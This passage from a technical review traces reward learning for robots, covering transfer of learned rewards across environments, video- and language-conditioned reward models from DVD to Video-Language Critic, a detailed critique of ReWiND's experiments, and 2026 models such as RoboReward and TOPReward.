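of the best value under the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem and on the kind of noise in the experts' choices. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large.

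They also have a result for one expert. If D now stands for the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible, the loss under new dynamics is at most

(2/η) max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. It is small when the dynamics are similar.

This result is compatible with that of Skalse and Abate, who found no guarantee for even the smallest change of dynamics, because the two rest on different criteria and assumptions. Skalse and Abate require exactly the right optimal policy, or a small distance between rewards regardless of their scale, and place no limit on the rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour accept a small loss and limit the size of the rewards. In the example with X and Y, if the learner could add or subtract at most 2 instead of 1,000, the action would gain only 0.04 in the new environment.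 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for arbitrary dynamics also uses a second expert, whom Skalse and Abate's learner does not have.

The guarantee is far from practical, though. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound on the loss contains the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/λ), where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and H = 1/(1 − γ). With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, these two factors alone multiply ε̂ by about 8 × 10¹⁵. The number of demonstrations Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs grows with 1/ε̂², so nobody could collect enough to make the bound useful. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

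Their experiments support the idea that the angle matters. They learned a reward from two experts on a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, then tested it in a south wind and in a windless grid with the action labels shifted. Stronger winds made the experts' environments more different, and the rewards transferred better to both test environments. However, they used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, which is a lot for a small grid.

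### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

The usual way to transfer a reward is to learn it in the old environment (the source), then hold it fixed while finding a policy for the new one (the target). Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is better to solve both problems at once. Their learner has recordings of an expert in the source, such as a driver on a test track. It also has recordings of how the target responds to actions, such as a car on city streets, and these need not come from an expert.

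They write the problem as two equations. The first, b₁(q₁) = 0, determines a function q₁ that gives the reward in the source. The second, b₂(q₁, q₂) = 0, uses that reward to determine the action values q₂ in the target. The sequential method solves the first equation and inserts the answer into the second. The joint method looks for a balance point of

(β/2)‖q₁‖² + ½‖q₂‖² + ⟨l₁, b₁(q₁)⟩ + ⟨l₂, b₂(q₁, q₂)⟩,

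minimising over q₁ and q₂ and maximising over l₁ and l₂, which penalise violations of the two equations. The weight β controls how strongly the method prefers a small q₁.

With exact data, both methods give the same answer. With limited data, a small error δ in solving the source equation adds an error proportional to δ to the sequential method's target equation. In the joint method, l₁ accounts for how much each source error would affect the target, which cancels that term and leaves one of order δ². Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would then contribute about 0.01. Both methods still have errors from limited data about the dynamics. Hao and colleagues also prove bounds on the final policy's loss, and tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with their comparison.

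The joint method needs source recordings that also cover the situations the target policy will encounter, and these may be hard to get if the two environments differ a lot. Hao and colleagues also resolve the ambiguity in the reward by assuming that the average reward in every state is known for some chosen policy, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. If doing nothing is worse in some states than in others, the learned reward will be wrong, and neither method can correct the error. Their theorems therefore address how to use data efficiently after an assumption like this has determined which reward to look for.

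### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If different dynamics make demonstrations more informative, a learner could choose the dynamics before requesting a demonstration. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. For each available set of dynamics P, a matrix H_P describes how strongly the expert's best policy responds to small changes in θ. Demonstrations under P can never reveal differences in θ along directions in which the policy doesn't respond.

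Let H_k be the sum of these matrices over the first k rounds of demonstrations. The gain from asking under P is

g_k(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖,

with a generalised inverse if some directions remain unknown. It is large when P is informative about something the learner knows little about. Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about the first weight and 4 about the second. Dynamics that add 10 units about the first have a gain of 0.1, while dynamics that add only 2 about the second have a gain of 0.5. The learner should choose the latter, even though they provide less information in total.

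Once the reward estimate is reliable enough, the loss from using it under P is, with high probability, at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for all P. The learner collects its next demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest gain, where this guarantee is weakest. The worst loss over the available dynamics falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The same rate holds for dynamics outside this set, apart from an error that demonstrations within the set cannot remove.

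In their experiments, Villin and colleagues learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against, including an earlier one that designs its own environments. But their method requires knowing the features, the dynamics and how noisy the expert is. An expert who departs from the assumed model adds an error proportional to the expert's own loss.

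### The same goal in every environment

All these results assume that the true reward stays the same. Subtracting one expert's equation from another's removes the reward only if both experts share it. If the patient worker enjoyed training and the impatient one hated it, the learner would wrongly attribute the whole difference in their choices to patience. With more than two actions there are more equations than unknown values, so often no single reward will fit two experts with different goals. A learner with exact data could detect this conflict, but one with noisy recordings might mistake it for sampling error and settle on a compromise.

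Transfer to "any dynamics" therefore does not include transfer to a new goal. Demonstrations of closing a door in two sufficiently different environments could identify, up to a constant, the reward for closing it, but not the reward for opening it.

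## Naming the task in words or pictures, 2021 to 2024

A reward function whose only inputs are states and actions has to be replaced when the goal changes. From 2021, researchers who train robots from camera images developed rewards with a second input, a description of the task:

R(behaviour, task description).

The behaviour is usually an image or a video of the robot's attempt. The description can be a sentence, a picture of the finished state, or a video of somebody doing the task. For a new goal, the user changes the description and keeps the network. PEMIRL and MPG already took a task description as input, but it had to be a demonstration from the same sort of robot, and the networks learned to interpret it by training on related tasks in the same setting.

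No robotics laboratory can record enough tasks to cover what people mean by "open", "fold" or "behind", so these methods rely mostly on pretraining to link a new description to the right behaviour. The pretraining uses large collections of images, video and text not made for robots. A network trained on many captioned clips of people opening jars and drawers has some basis for scoring a robot that opens a cupboard. How well this works depends partly on how closely the robot's camera images resemble the pretraining data.

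### Judging whether two videos show the same task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, describe a new task with one video of a person doing it. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) takes two videos and estimates the probability that both show the same task. Each training example consists of two videos of one task, d and d', and a video e of another task. Training maximises

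log R(d, d') + log(1 − R(d, e)).

The videos come from a small set of robot recordings and from Something-Something, a public collection of about 220,000 clips in which people perform 174 basic actions. Since a matching pair may include one video of a robot and one of a person, the network must learn to ignore the difference between a gripper and a hand.

To choose its actions, the robot uses a second network that predicts what the camera would see after a given sequence of actions. DVD scores many such predictions against the human video, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

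In simulation, Chen and colleagues trained DVD on robot recordings of three tasks, including opening a drawer, and tested it on three others. The figures are success rates.

| Training videos | Close drawer | Turn tap right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
| Robot only | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
| Robot, and people doing nine other tasks | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |

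Human videos of unrelated actions clearly helped, although adding three more kinds of action lowered the average to 46%. On a real robot arm, with a new task in a new setting, DVD succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts when trained with human videos of six tasks, and in 6 of 20 without any human videos. However, the tasks were not entirely new to DVD, because the researchers had pretrained its video encoder on the whole collection of human videos, which includes people doing the target tasks.

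DVD also needs labelled robot demonstrations of its training tasks, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on coarse movements. It still needs a demonstration of each new task, but a person can film one in any kitchen, without a robot and without recording any actions.

### Comparing an image with a sentence

A sentence is cheaper still. CLIP, a model from 2021, consists of one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned images makes the two embeddings point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use this similarity as the reward, with no further training of CLIP:

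R(s) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x is the embedding of the sentence and y that of the current camera image. The reward is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simulated humanoid trained with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" learned five of eight poses with 100% success, including the splits and the lotus position. It succeeded in putting its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers judged success by watching the recordings, so the scores are somewhat subjective.

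The reward depended heavily on the appearance of the simulator. The robot succeeded at kneeling 36% of the time with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with a better camera angle as well. The reward also depended on the size of CLIP. The robot learned to kneel with the largest of four versions but scored 0% with the other three.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) also used CLIP without further training, and trained a single agent to pursue thousands of goals stated in language. A single image works for goals recognisable from the final state, but it doesn't show whether a half-open door is opening or closing.

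### One video or one sentence

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares whole videos instead. It uses S3D, a network pretrained on short captioned clips of people's everyday activities, with no robots among them. S3D turns the task description, which can be a sentence or a single video, into an embedding z_d, and the video of the robot's attempt into an embedding z_v. The reward is their dot product, z_d · z_v, which the robot receives only at the end of the attempt.

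Sontakke and colleagues gave RoboCLIP, GAIL and AIRL one demonstration each. RoboCLIP's agents did two to three times as well as the others on simulated manipulation tasks, even though GAIL and AIRL received the exact states and RoboCLIP's reward used only images. RoboCLIP's demonstration could also be an animation of a hand pressing a button, or a phone video of a person opening a fridge. These results are good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations a new task needs, at least for simple tasks.

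One experiment reused an old demonstration for a new goal. Sontakke and colleagues had a video of a robot pushing a button and wanted a reward for closing a drawer, so they edited the embedding:

z_new = z_video(pushing the button) − z_text("red button") + z_text("green drawer").

An agent trained on this reward did better than one trained on a sentence alone. The words supply information about the new goal that the old video lacks, and pretraining makes it possible to combine the words with the video.

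On harder tasks, such as opening a tap or pushing a coffee cup, robots trained with RoboCLIP often approached the object but didn't finish the task, so Sontakke and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy on a robot demonstration of the target task. They also used the true reward to pick the best policy from each training run, which would not be possible on a real robot without a true reward.

### Distances learned from video

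A reward given only at the end of a task gives the robot little guidance along the way. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), which scores every step. The user supplies a picture of the finished state, and the network embeds images so that the distance between two of them reflects how long it takes to get from one state to the other.

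VIP learns this from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Training treats the last frame of each clip as a goal and aims for distances that satisfy

d(frame, goal) = 1 + γ d(next frame, goal).

With γ at 0.9, frames one, two and three steps before the goal should have distances of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The equation contains no actions, so videos of people are enough to learn these distances. The robot's reward for a step is the reduction in distance, for example 0.9 for moving from 1.9 to 1. Ma and colleagues point out that this is a reward for being close to the goal plus a potential-shaping term.

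In tests on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three camera positions, a planner that searched for actions with high VIP rewards solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could search more widely. With rewards from other pretrained networks, a wider search often made the results worse, because the planner found actions that scored well without advancing the task.

Ma and colleagues also tested VIP on a real robot, with about 20 demonstrations of each task. They trained a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, giving more weight to those with higher VIP rewards. This policy folded a towel in 90% of attempts, compared with 20% for a policy that copied all actions equally. The policy needed the demonstrations to learn the movements, although VIP could score towel folding without them. A paper can therefore correctly call its reward zero-shot and still collect demonstrations of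 the target task.

One picture can't fully specify some tasks, such as those with required intermediate steps. VIP's distance is also the same in both directions, so breaking an egg and putting it back together count as equally hard.

Language-Image Value learning (*LIV*; Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets a user name the task with either a sentence or a picture. It starts from CLIP and trains on 90,000 captioned video clips of people in kitchens, combining VIP's objective with CLIP's matching of images and captions. A planner using LIV's reward for tasks stated in language succeeded 1.3% of the time in a simulated kitchen and 29.7% in Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Fine-tuning LIV on data from each environment raised these figures to 20.0% and 55.2%.

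The kitchen data were demonstrations of the same five tasks that the researchers then tested, so the improvement there depended on demonstrations of the target tasks. In Meta-World, the data were a million steps of random movement, with descriptions added afterwards. Random movement is much easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but somebody still had to gather and label it in the target environment.

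### Ranking later frames above earlier ones

A network can match many captions to videos simply by recognising the objects in them. "Open the door" and "close the door" both go with a door, so a reward based on matching alone may not show which way the task is going. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, therefore also train on the order of events. Their network gives a score S to the part of a video seen so far, together with a sentence. In successful recordings, training penalises every fall in the score by

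max(0, S(first t frames) − S(first t + 1 frames)).

Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 would lead to a penalty of 0.1 for the third frame. The training data also includes failed attempts, so that the network can't give a high score just because the right objects are present.

Alakuijala and colleagues trained the critic on 40 Meta-World tasks, then used it to train policies for six others, with only a sentence describing each. These policies succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 59% for policies trained with the best of five earlier language-based rewards and 41% for policies trained only on a signal of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They measured each success rate after the amount of training a policy needs to solve the task with a hand-written reward.

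Policies trained with the critic also received the true success signal throughout, so someone still had to provide a way to detect success on each new task. Training the critic on 698,000 recordings of real robots in other laboratories raised average success across 25 simulated tasks from 58% to 63%, while training it on recordings from Meta-World itself, including the tested tasks, raised average success to 78%.

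### Putting shuffled frames in order

By 2024, commercial vision-language models could process dozens of images along with written instructions. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training it on robot data. In the paper's method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), the model receives a task description and 30 frames of a video, and estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame.

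If the frames are in order, the model tends to return steadily rising percentages whatever the robot does. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffle them, so the model has to rate each frame by its contents. They leave the first frame in place because many videos look equally plausible in reverse.

The measure of accuracy is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames, which is 1 for a perfect match. Estimates of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100 for five successive frames give 0.9. On 1,000 recordings from 50 robot datasets, most correlations were strongly positive, and GVL did better than LIV with both sentences and goal images. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the estimates further, even when the examples came from other tasks or showed people instead of robots. Demonstrations can therefore help with a new task without showing that task.

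The test mostly used successful recordings, in which later frames are closer to the goal. A high correlation on these recordings doesn't show that the scores would teach a robot a new task from scratch. GVL also works on whole recordings, which limits its use while the robot is still acting.

### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward as a computer program, as it does in Eureka, a 2023 system. The program might subtract a door's hinge angle from the reward at each step if the goal is to close the door, and add the angle if the goal is to open it. The user needs only a new instruction for each goal, and a person can read and correct the resulting formula.

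However, the program needs the hinge angle. A simulator can provide it exactly, while a robot in an ordinary kitchen has to estimate it from camera images. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore consider reward code most practical in simulation or in places with suitable sensors.

### What later systems kept

According to the same survey, most reward models that track progress now take the goal as a sentence, although a sentence can leave out physical details that a picture or video would show. Many reward models also now score a recording up to the present moment, as Video-Language Critic did, because this lets a robot receive rewards during an attempt.

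Some recent systems, such as TOPReward, still use a vision-language model without further training. TOPReward prompts the model with a question about whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. According to the survey, such scores reflect general knowledge about images and language more than they measure progress in a calibrated way, so they often need rescaling or a threshold. Other systems train the model to predict progress directly. ReWiND and Robometer do this with robot recordings and use several of the methods from 2021 to 2024 as baselines.

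The order of frames remains a common source of training labels. If a successful recording lasts 20 seconds, the frame at 10 seconds gets a progress score of 0.5. No person has to label each frame, but this method assumes that the robot advances at a steady pace. Failed attempts also need labels from another source.

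## ReWiND and rewards for unseen tasks, 2025

Zhang and colleagues presented ReWiND at a robotics conference in September 2025 and took its name from "rewards without new demonstrations". For a new task, the user supplies only a sentence. The system's training examples of failure are successful recordings with a part played backwards.

Before the robot learns a new task, somebody records 15 to 20 other tasks, about five times each, in the place where the robot will work. Zhang and colleagues use these recordings to train the reward model and then a starting policy, which the robot improves by practising the new task.

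### Progress labels and rewinding

The reward model R takes the frames of an attempt so far, o₁ to o_t, together with an instruction z, and returns a progress score from 0 to 1. In a recording of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. Training also pairs the instruction with recordings of other tasks, for which every target is 0. The loss is

Σ (R(o₁…o_t, z) − t/T)² + Σ R(o'₁…o'_t, z)²,

where o' is a recording of another task. The second sum keeps the model from giving a high score to any skilful movement, whatever the instruction.

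A model trained only on successful recordings might simply learn that later frames score higher, and it would then reward a robot that was failing. Recording failures on purpose is extra work, so Zhang and colleagues make them from the successes. They pick a random frame i, keep the video up to that point, and add some of the preceding frames in reverse order. The t-th reversed frame gets the target (i − t)/T. A 10-frame video reversed at frame 6 for three frames gives these labels:

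| Position in the new video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Frames 7 to 10 of the original go unused. If the gripper closes on a cup at frame 6, the new video seems to show the robot grasping the cup and then letting go. Frame 5 appears twice with the same target, so the model can't do well by counting elapsed time. During training, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound. A tenth of the rewound videos reverse only the last three frames, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed.

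Some rewound videos are physically impossible. Zhang and colleagues reply that a robot will never produce such sequences, so the scores these sequences get don't matter. *RoboReward* (2026) criticises the method for ignoring the demonstration's content. Many failures also don't look like a success in reverse. For instance, a robot that knocks the cup off the table reaches a state that no rewound video contains.

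### Preparing for new instructions

A network can't learn what most instructions mean from a hundred recordings of 20 tasks, so four fifths of the training data comes from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. Zhang and colleagues selected about 356,000 recordings with 59,000 different instructions, and looked for instructions that name objects or directions, such as dragging a circle to the left of a star. They also used a language model to write five to ten alternative wordings for each instruction in their own demonstrations.

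Two pretrained networks, DINOv2 for images and MiniLM for sentences, turn the inputs into lists of numbers. Training leaves both networks unchanged, or "frozen", and adjusts only a small transformer that predicts progress from these numbers. In early experiments, adjusting the pretrained networks sometimes made the model worse at new tasks.

The transformer needs some information about the order of the frames, for example to tell pushing from pulling. But if every frame is labeled with its position, the model can predict progress from the positions alone, without using the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore label only the first frame.

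### Practising the new task

The finished reward model scores every step of the local demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues then train a policy on these scores by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing recordings without practice. The policy takes an instruction as input, so it can at least attempt a task it has never seen.

To learn a new task, the robot repeatedly attempts the instruction, the reward model scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. Zhang and his co-author Jesse Zhang explain in Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025) that the reward model no longer changes at this stage. ReWiND differs in this way from GAIL and VICE, whose classifiers keep training alongside the policy.

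The robot also receives a bonus when it succeeds, triggered by a signal from outside the reward model. Without the bonus, the robot would often earn more by stalling near the end of the task than by finishing it, because the reward at each step is the progress score itself and success ends the attempt. In simulation, an attempt lasts at most 128 steps, so a robot that hovers at a score of 0.9 can earn about 115, less than the bonus of 200.

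### Scoring 17 unseen tasks

The simulated tests used Meta-World, with five demonstrations from a scripted controller for each of 20 training tasks. Zhang and colleagues first compared reward models on 17 other tasks without training any policies. They measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and time in successful recordings, and checked whether the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They repeated the correlation test with four wordings of each instruction. A perfect score is 1 in every column of the table.

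| Reward model | Successful recordings | Ordering of attempts | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.04 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| RoboCLIP | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

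Ranking attempts correctly matters most for reinforcement learning, because a robot learning a new task fails most of the time at first. Each task has only three groups to rank, so its score can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. ReWiND's average of 0.82 could mean that it ranked the groups correctly in 11 tasks and swapped two neighbouring groups in the other six. The test used only two attempts of each kind per task, so small differences between models are not very informative.

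The fairest comparison uses the version of ReWiND trained without Open X-Embodiment, because the fine-tuned LIV and Video-Language Critic trained on the same 100 demonstrations. That version was about as good as Video-Language Critic on successful recordings and much better than both of those models at ordering attempts. Video-Language Critic was probably at a disadvantage because it is designed to train on failed attempts as well and the demonstrations contained none, though the purpose of rewinding is to avoid having to collect failures.

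In a smaller test with recordings from a real robot, Zhang and colleagues trained on 15 tasks and tested on five others. ReWiND's scores on those five had a rank correlation of 0.91 with time, and GVL came second with 0.57.

### Learning eight of them

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on eight of the 17 tasks, with 100,000 steps of practice and three runs per task. ReWiND's success rate was 79%, compared with about 40% for Video-Language Critic, the best alternative. Policies that practised with only the success bonus stayed near zero, below the starting policy's success rate before any practice. Every method had the same bonus and training procedure, so this is good evidence that the progress scores caused the difference in success rates.

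The 79% is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs, so it leaves out the worst quarter. This matters because the results varied between tasks. For example, no method reached an average of 40% at sweeping an object into a hole. Zhang and colleagues also chose the eight tasks because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them.

Some of these tasks reverse the goal of a training task. The demonstrations showed how to open a window and unlock a door, and the new tasks were to close the window and lock the door. ReWiND can reward these reversed goals because, unlike a classical reward function, it takes the instruction as an input.

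Other tasks are closer to the training set. For example, pressing a button behind a wall combines two training tasks, pressing a button with no wall and pressing one from above over a wall. Zhang and colleagues chose all 17 test tasks because each has something in common with a training task. The results therefore support using ReWiND for new goals among familiar objects, but give little evidence about how it would perform on a task unlike any in the demonstrations.

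### An hour of practice on a real robot

The real robot had two low-cost arms mounted on a table. The reward model trained on five demonstrations per task, but the starting policy needed ten. About an hour of practice on each of five tasks raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic's reward, it rose only from 8% to 10%.

Two of the five tasks, separating two cups and folding a towel, were not new. In the other three, the robot had to open a red bin surrounded by clutter, put an orange cup on a red plate that was farther away than in the demonstrations, and put "the fruit-colored object" in a box. After practice, the robot succeeded in 50% to 100% of its ten trials, depending on the task. Even if the two familiar tasks had the highest scores, the other three would average 57%. That is a large improvement, although ten trials give only a rough estimate for any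 one task.

All three count as unseen because the paper uses the term for changed scenes as well as changed goals. But the robot's 20 training tasks include opening the red bin and putting the orange cup on the red plate. The fruit-coloured object was apparently the orange cup, since Zhang and colleagues label the recording on their project page "Put the orange cup in the box", which is also a training task. The robot had therefore already seen demonstrations of every goal, so the real-robot experiment tests changed scenes and wording. The evidence for new goals comes from the simulator.

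### What the local demonstrations add

Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the Meta-World reward tests to see which parts mattered.

| Version | Successful recordings, unseen tasks | Ordering of attempts | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| No demonstrations from the target environment | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
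| No Open X-Embodiment data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| No generated instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Position marked on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Removing the demonstrations from the target environment cut the score for ordering attempts from 0.82 to 0.18, where a random order would score 0 on average. The model needed these demonstrations even though they showed none of the test tasks. Presumably it learns from them what the robot and its surroundings look like, and which visible changes count as progress there. The drop may be especially large because Meta-World is a simulator and the Open X-Embodiment recordings show real robots. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same test on their real robot arms, where the drop might be smaller.

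The version without local demonstrations still scored 0.77 on successful recordings. That score alone would make it seem almost as good as the full system, but its rewards barely distinguished success from failure. Marking the position of every frame had a similar but milder effect, raising the score on successful recordings and lowering the score for distinguishing success from failure. These results support the earlier caution about GVL, whose main evidence was its high correlations on successful recordings.

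### Human help and failures

On the real robot, a person watches the practice, signals each success and puts the objects back afterwards. Zhang and colleagues say a threshold, such as a progress score above 0.9, can't replace the person's signal, because the range of scores varies from one unseen task to another. In the interview with Robohub, they name automatic success detection as a goal for future versions.

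The starting policy also limits what the robot can learn. To prevent random and possibly damaging movements, training penalises the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. When the penalty was too weak, the robot could learn to move a cup with its arm instead of picking it up. But the penalty also makes mistakes in the starting behaviour hard to correct. If the starting policy confidently performed the wrong task, practice with ReWiND's reward did not help.

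In another case the reward itself was wrong. Zhang and colleagues recorded the two arms successfully picking up a sponge, passing it from one to the other and scrubbing a plate, but the model's scores didn't follow progress on the task. They suggest the cause was hidden views of the sponge, poor camera angles, or the lack of two-armed robots in the Open X-Embodiment data. That data did include tasks with similar descriptions, but these weren't enough for the model to score the recording correctly.

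### Tests by other groups

Researchers soon used ReWiND as a baseline for newer reward models, including Robometer. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues also built a much larger version of ReWiND's network. Two papers that share no authors with ReWiND examine its weaknesses more closely.

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to using elapsed time as the measure of progress. Suppose one person flattens a T-shirt in 10 seconds and folds it in 40, while another starts with a badly crumpled shirt and takes 160 seconds to flatten it and 40 to fold it. The flat shirt gets a progress label of 10/50 = 0.2 in the first recording and 160/200 = 0.8 in the second, although the remaining work is the same. Chen and colleagues report labels that vary over exactly this range. *WARP-RM* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that people controlling a robot remotely pause, retry and recover at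 different points.

In SARM, people mark where each stage of a task begins and ends, and each stage counts for a fixed share of the total progress. In a test on 36 attempts at folding a T-shirt, SARM correctly classified 35 as successful, partly successful or failed, compared with 27 for ReWiND. ReWiND recognised all 12 successes and made its nine mistakes on the other 24 attempts. When Chen and colleagues removed rewinding from SARM, its score fell from 35 to 30, which independently supports that part of ReWiND. All the models had trained on T-shirt folding, so the comparison measures the quality of the labels, not performance on new tasks.

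In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ReWiND in changed scenes. They trained it on Open X-Embodiment and five demonstrations of the task, opening a box with a real robot arm. With this reward, the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials after 20 minutes of practice and in all 20 after 40 minutes. They then trained a policy for 30 minutes in each of several altered scenes, using the same reward model.

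| Change to the scene | ReWiND, successes out of 20 | Xu and colleagues' reward, successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 cm in each direction | 10 | 20 |
| Position shifted by 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 17 |

Xu and colleagues' own reward is a short program that calculates progress from the positions of tracked points on the gripper and the objects, so it depends much less on how the scene looks. It also needs five demonstrations of the target task, and would need new ones for a new goal. ReWiND did poorly here, although it had succeeded at opening a bin in clutter. The training data may be one reason, since ReWiND is designed to train on a range of local tasks, and five recordings of one box vary very little. Even so, a reward model trained on demonstrations of exactly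 the right task can still fail when the camera moves.

### Which demonstrations ReWiND saves

ReWiND removes the need for demonstrations of a new task if the robot already has demonstrations of related tasks in the same environment. In Meta-World, 100 demonstrations of 20 tasks prepared it for eight more tasks, which would have required another 40 demonstrations at the same rate of five per task. The 20 tasks still needed their own demonstrations, and the drop from 0.82 to 0.18 suggests that a robot in a very different environment would need a new set. ReWiND therefore requires about a hundred demonstrations per environment instead of a few for every task.

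The saving in human effort is harder to judge. An attempt on the real robot lasts up to 250 steps, or about eight seconds, and the hour of practice consists of 50,000 steps, so a person has to reset the scene around 200 times for each task. Recording ten demonstrations of similar length would probably take much less time. But demonstrations alone were not enough on this robot. The starting policy had ten demonstrations of each training task, including the two familiar test tasks, and it succeeded in no more than 20% of trials on any of the five test tasks. The robot needed the practice anyway, and ReWiND removes only the work of recording demonstrations of the new task.

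## Reward models trained on very large robot datasets, 2026

ReWiND removed the need for demonstrations of each new task, but it still used about a hundred demonstrations from the place where the robot would work. In 2026, several groups tried to avoid those too. They wanted a reward model that could score a robot's performance from only a video and an instruction, even if the robot, task and room were all absent from its training data. Most started with a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and trained it further on robot recordings from many laboratories.

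Public robot recordings mostly show successes, because people collect them to train policies by imitation. But a robot that is still learning mostly fails, so much of the work in 2026 went into finding or making examples of failure.

### Scores from 1 to 5

*RoboReward* turns recordings of successful attempts into examples of failure in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction, so a recording of a robot putting a cup on a plate might become a failed attempt to put the cup in a bowl. The second keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, leaving the task partly done. The resulting training set has about 45,000 scored attempts, and people checked the scores of another 2,831 attempts used for testing.

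The model gives each whole attempt a single score from 1 to 5. The researchers chose this scale after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, whether the scores were continuous or had five levels. Policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgment of success did much worse. In the same simulator, reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts produced better policies (correlation 0.83).

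The researchers then compared 22 vision-language models on the checked attempts. Their own two models came first and fourth, and no model did well on every kind of task. On a real robot, the larger of the two improved a policy more than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, though less than rewards from a person did.

### The probability of "true"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip this training and rely on a vision-language model's probability of answering "true" when asked whether the task is complete. The reward after t frames is

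r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

GVL instead asks a model to write percentages, which open models do badly. On 497 successful recordings, with the same open model, the rank correlation between scores and time was 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.32 for GVL. But TOPReward is sensitive to prompt format. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface imposes a chat format, TOPReward did worse than GVL on another set of recordings.

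The scores depend on the instruction. Over 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. Even a successful attempt typically gets a low probability of "true", so the score is useful mainly for comparing attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the probability of the whole instruction as the reward, which worked less well. They suspect this is because the model raises the probability of a word such as "apple" whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

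TOPReward needs no demonstrations to score a new task, but its real-robot experiment used 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks to train the policy. The policy copied the demonstrations, giving more weight to steps that raised the score. With partial credit for partly completed attempts, it scored 40.7 out of 60 across the six tasks, compared with 28.7 for copying without this weighting.

### A million recordings and three losses

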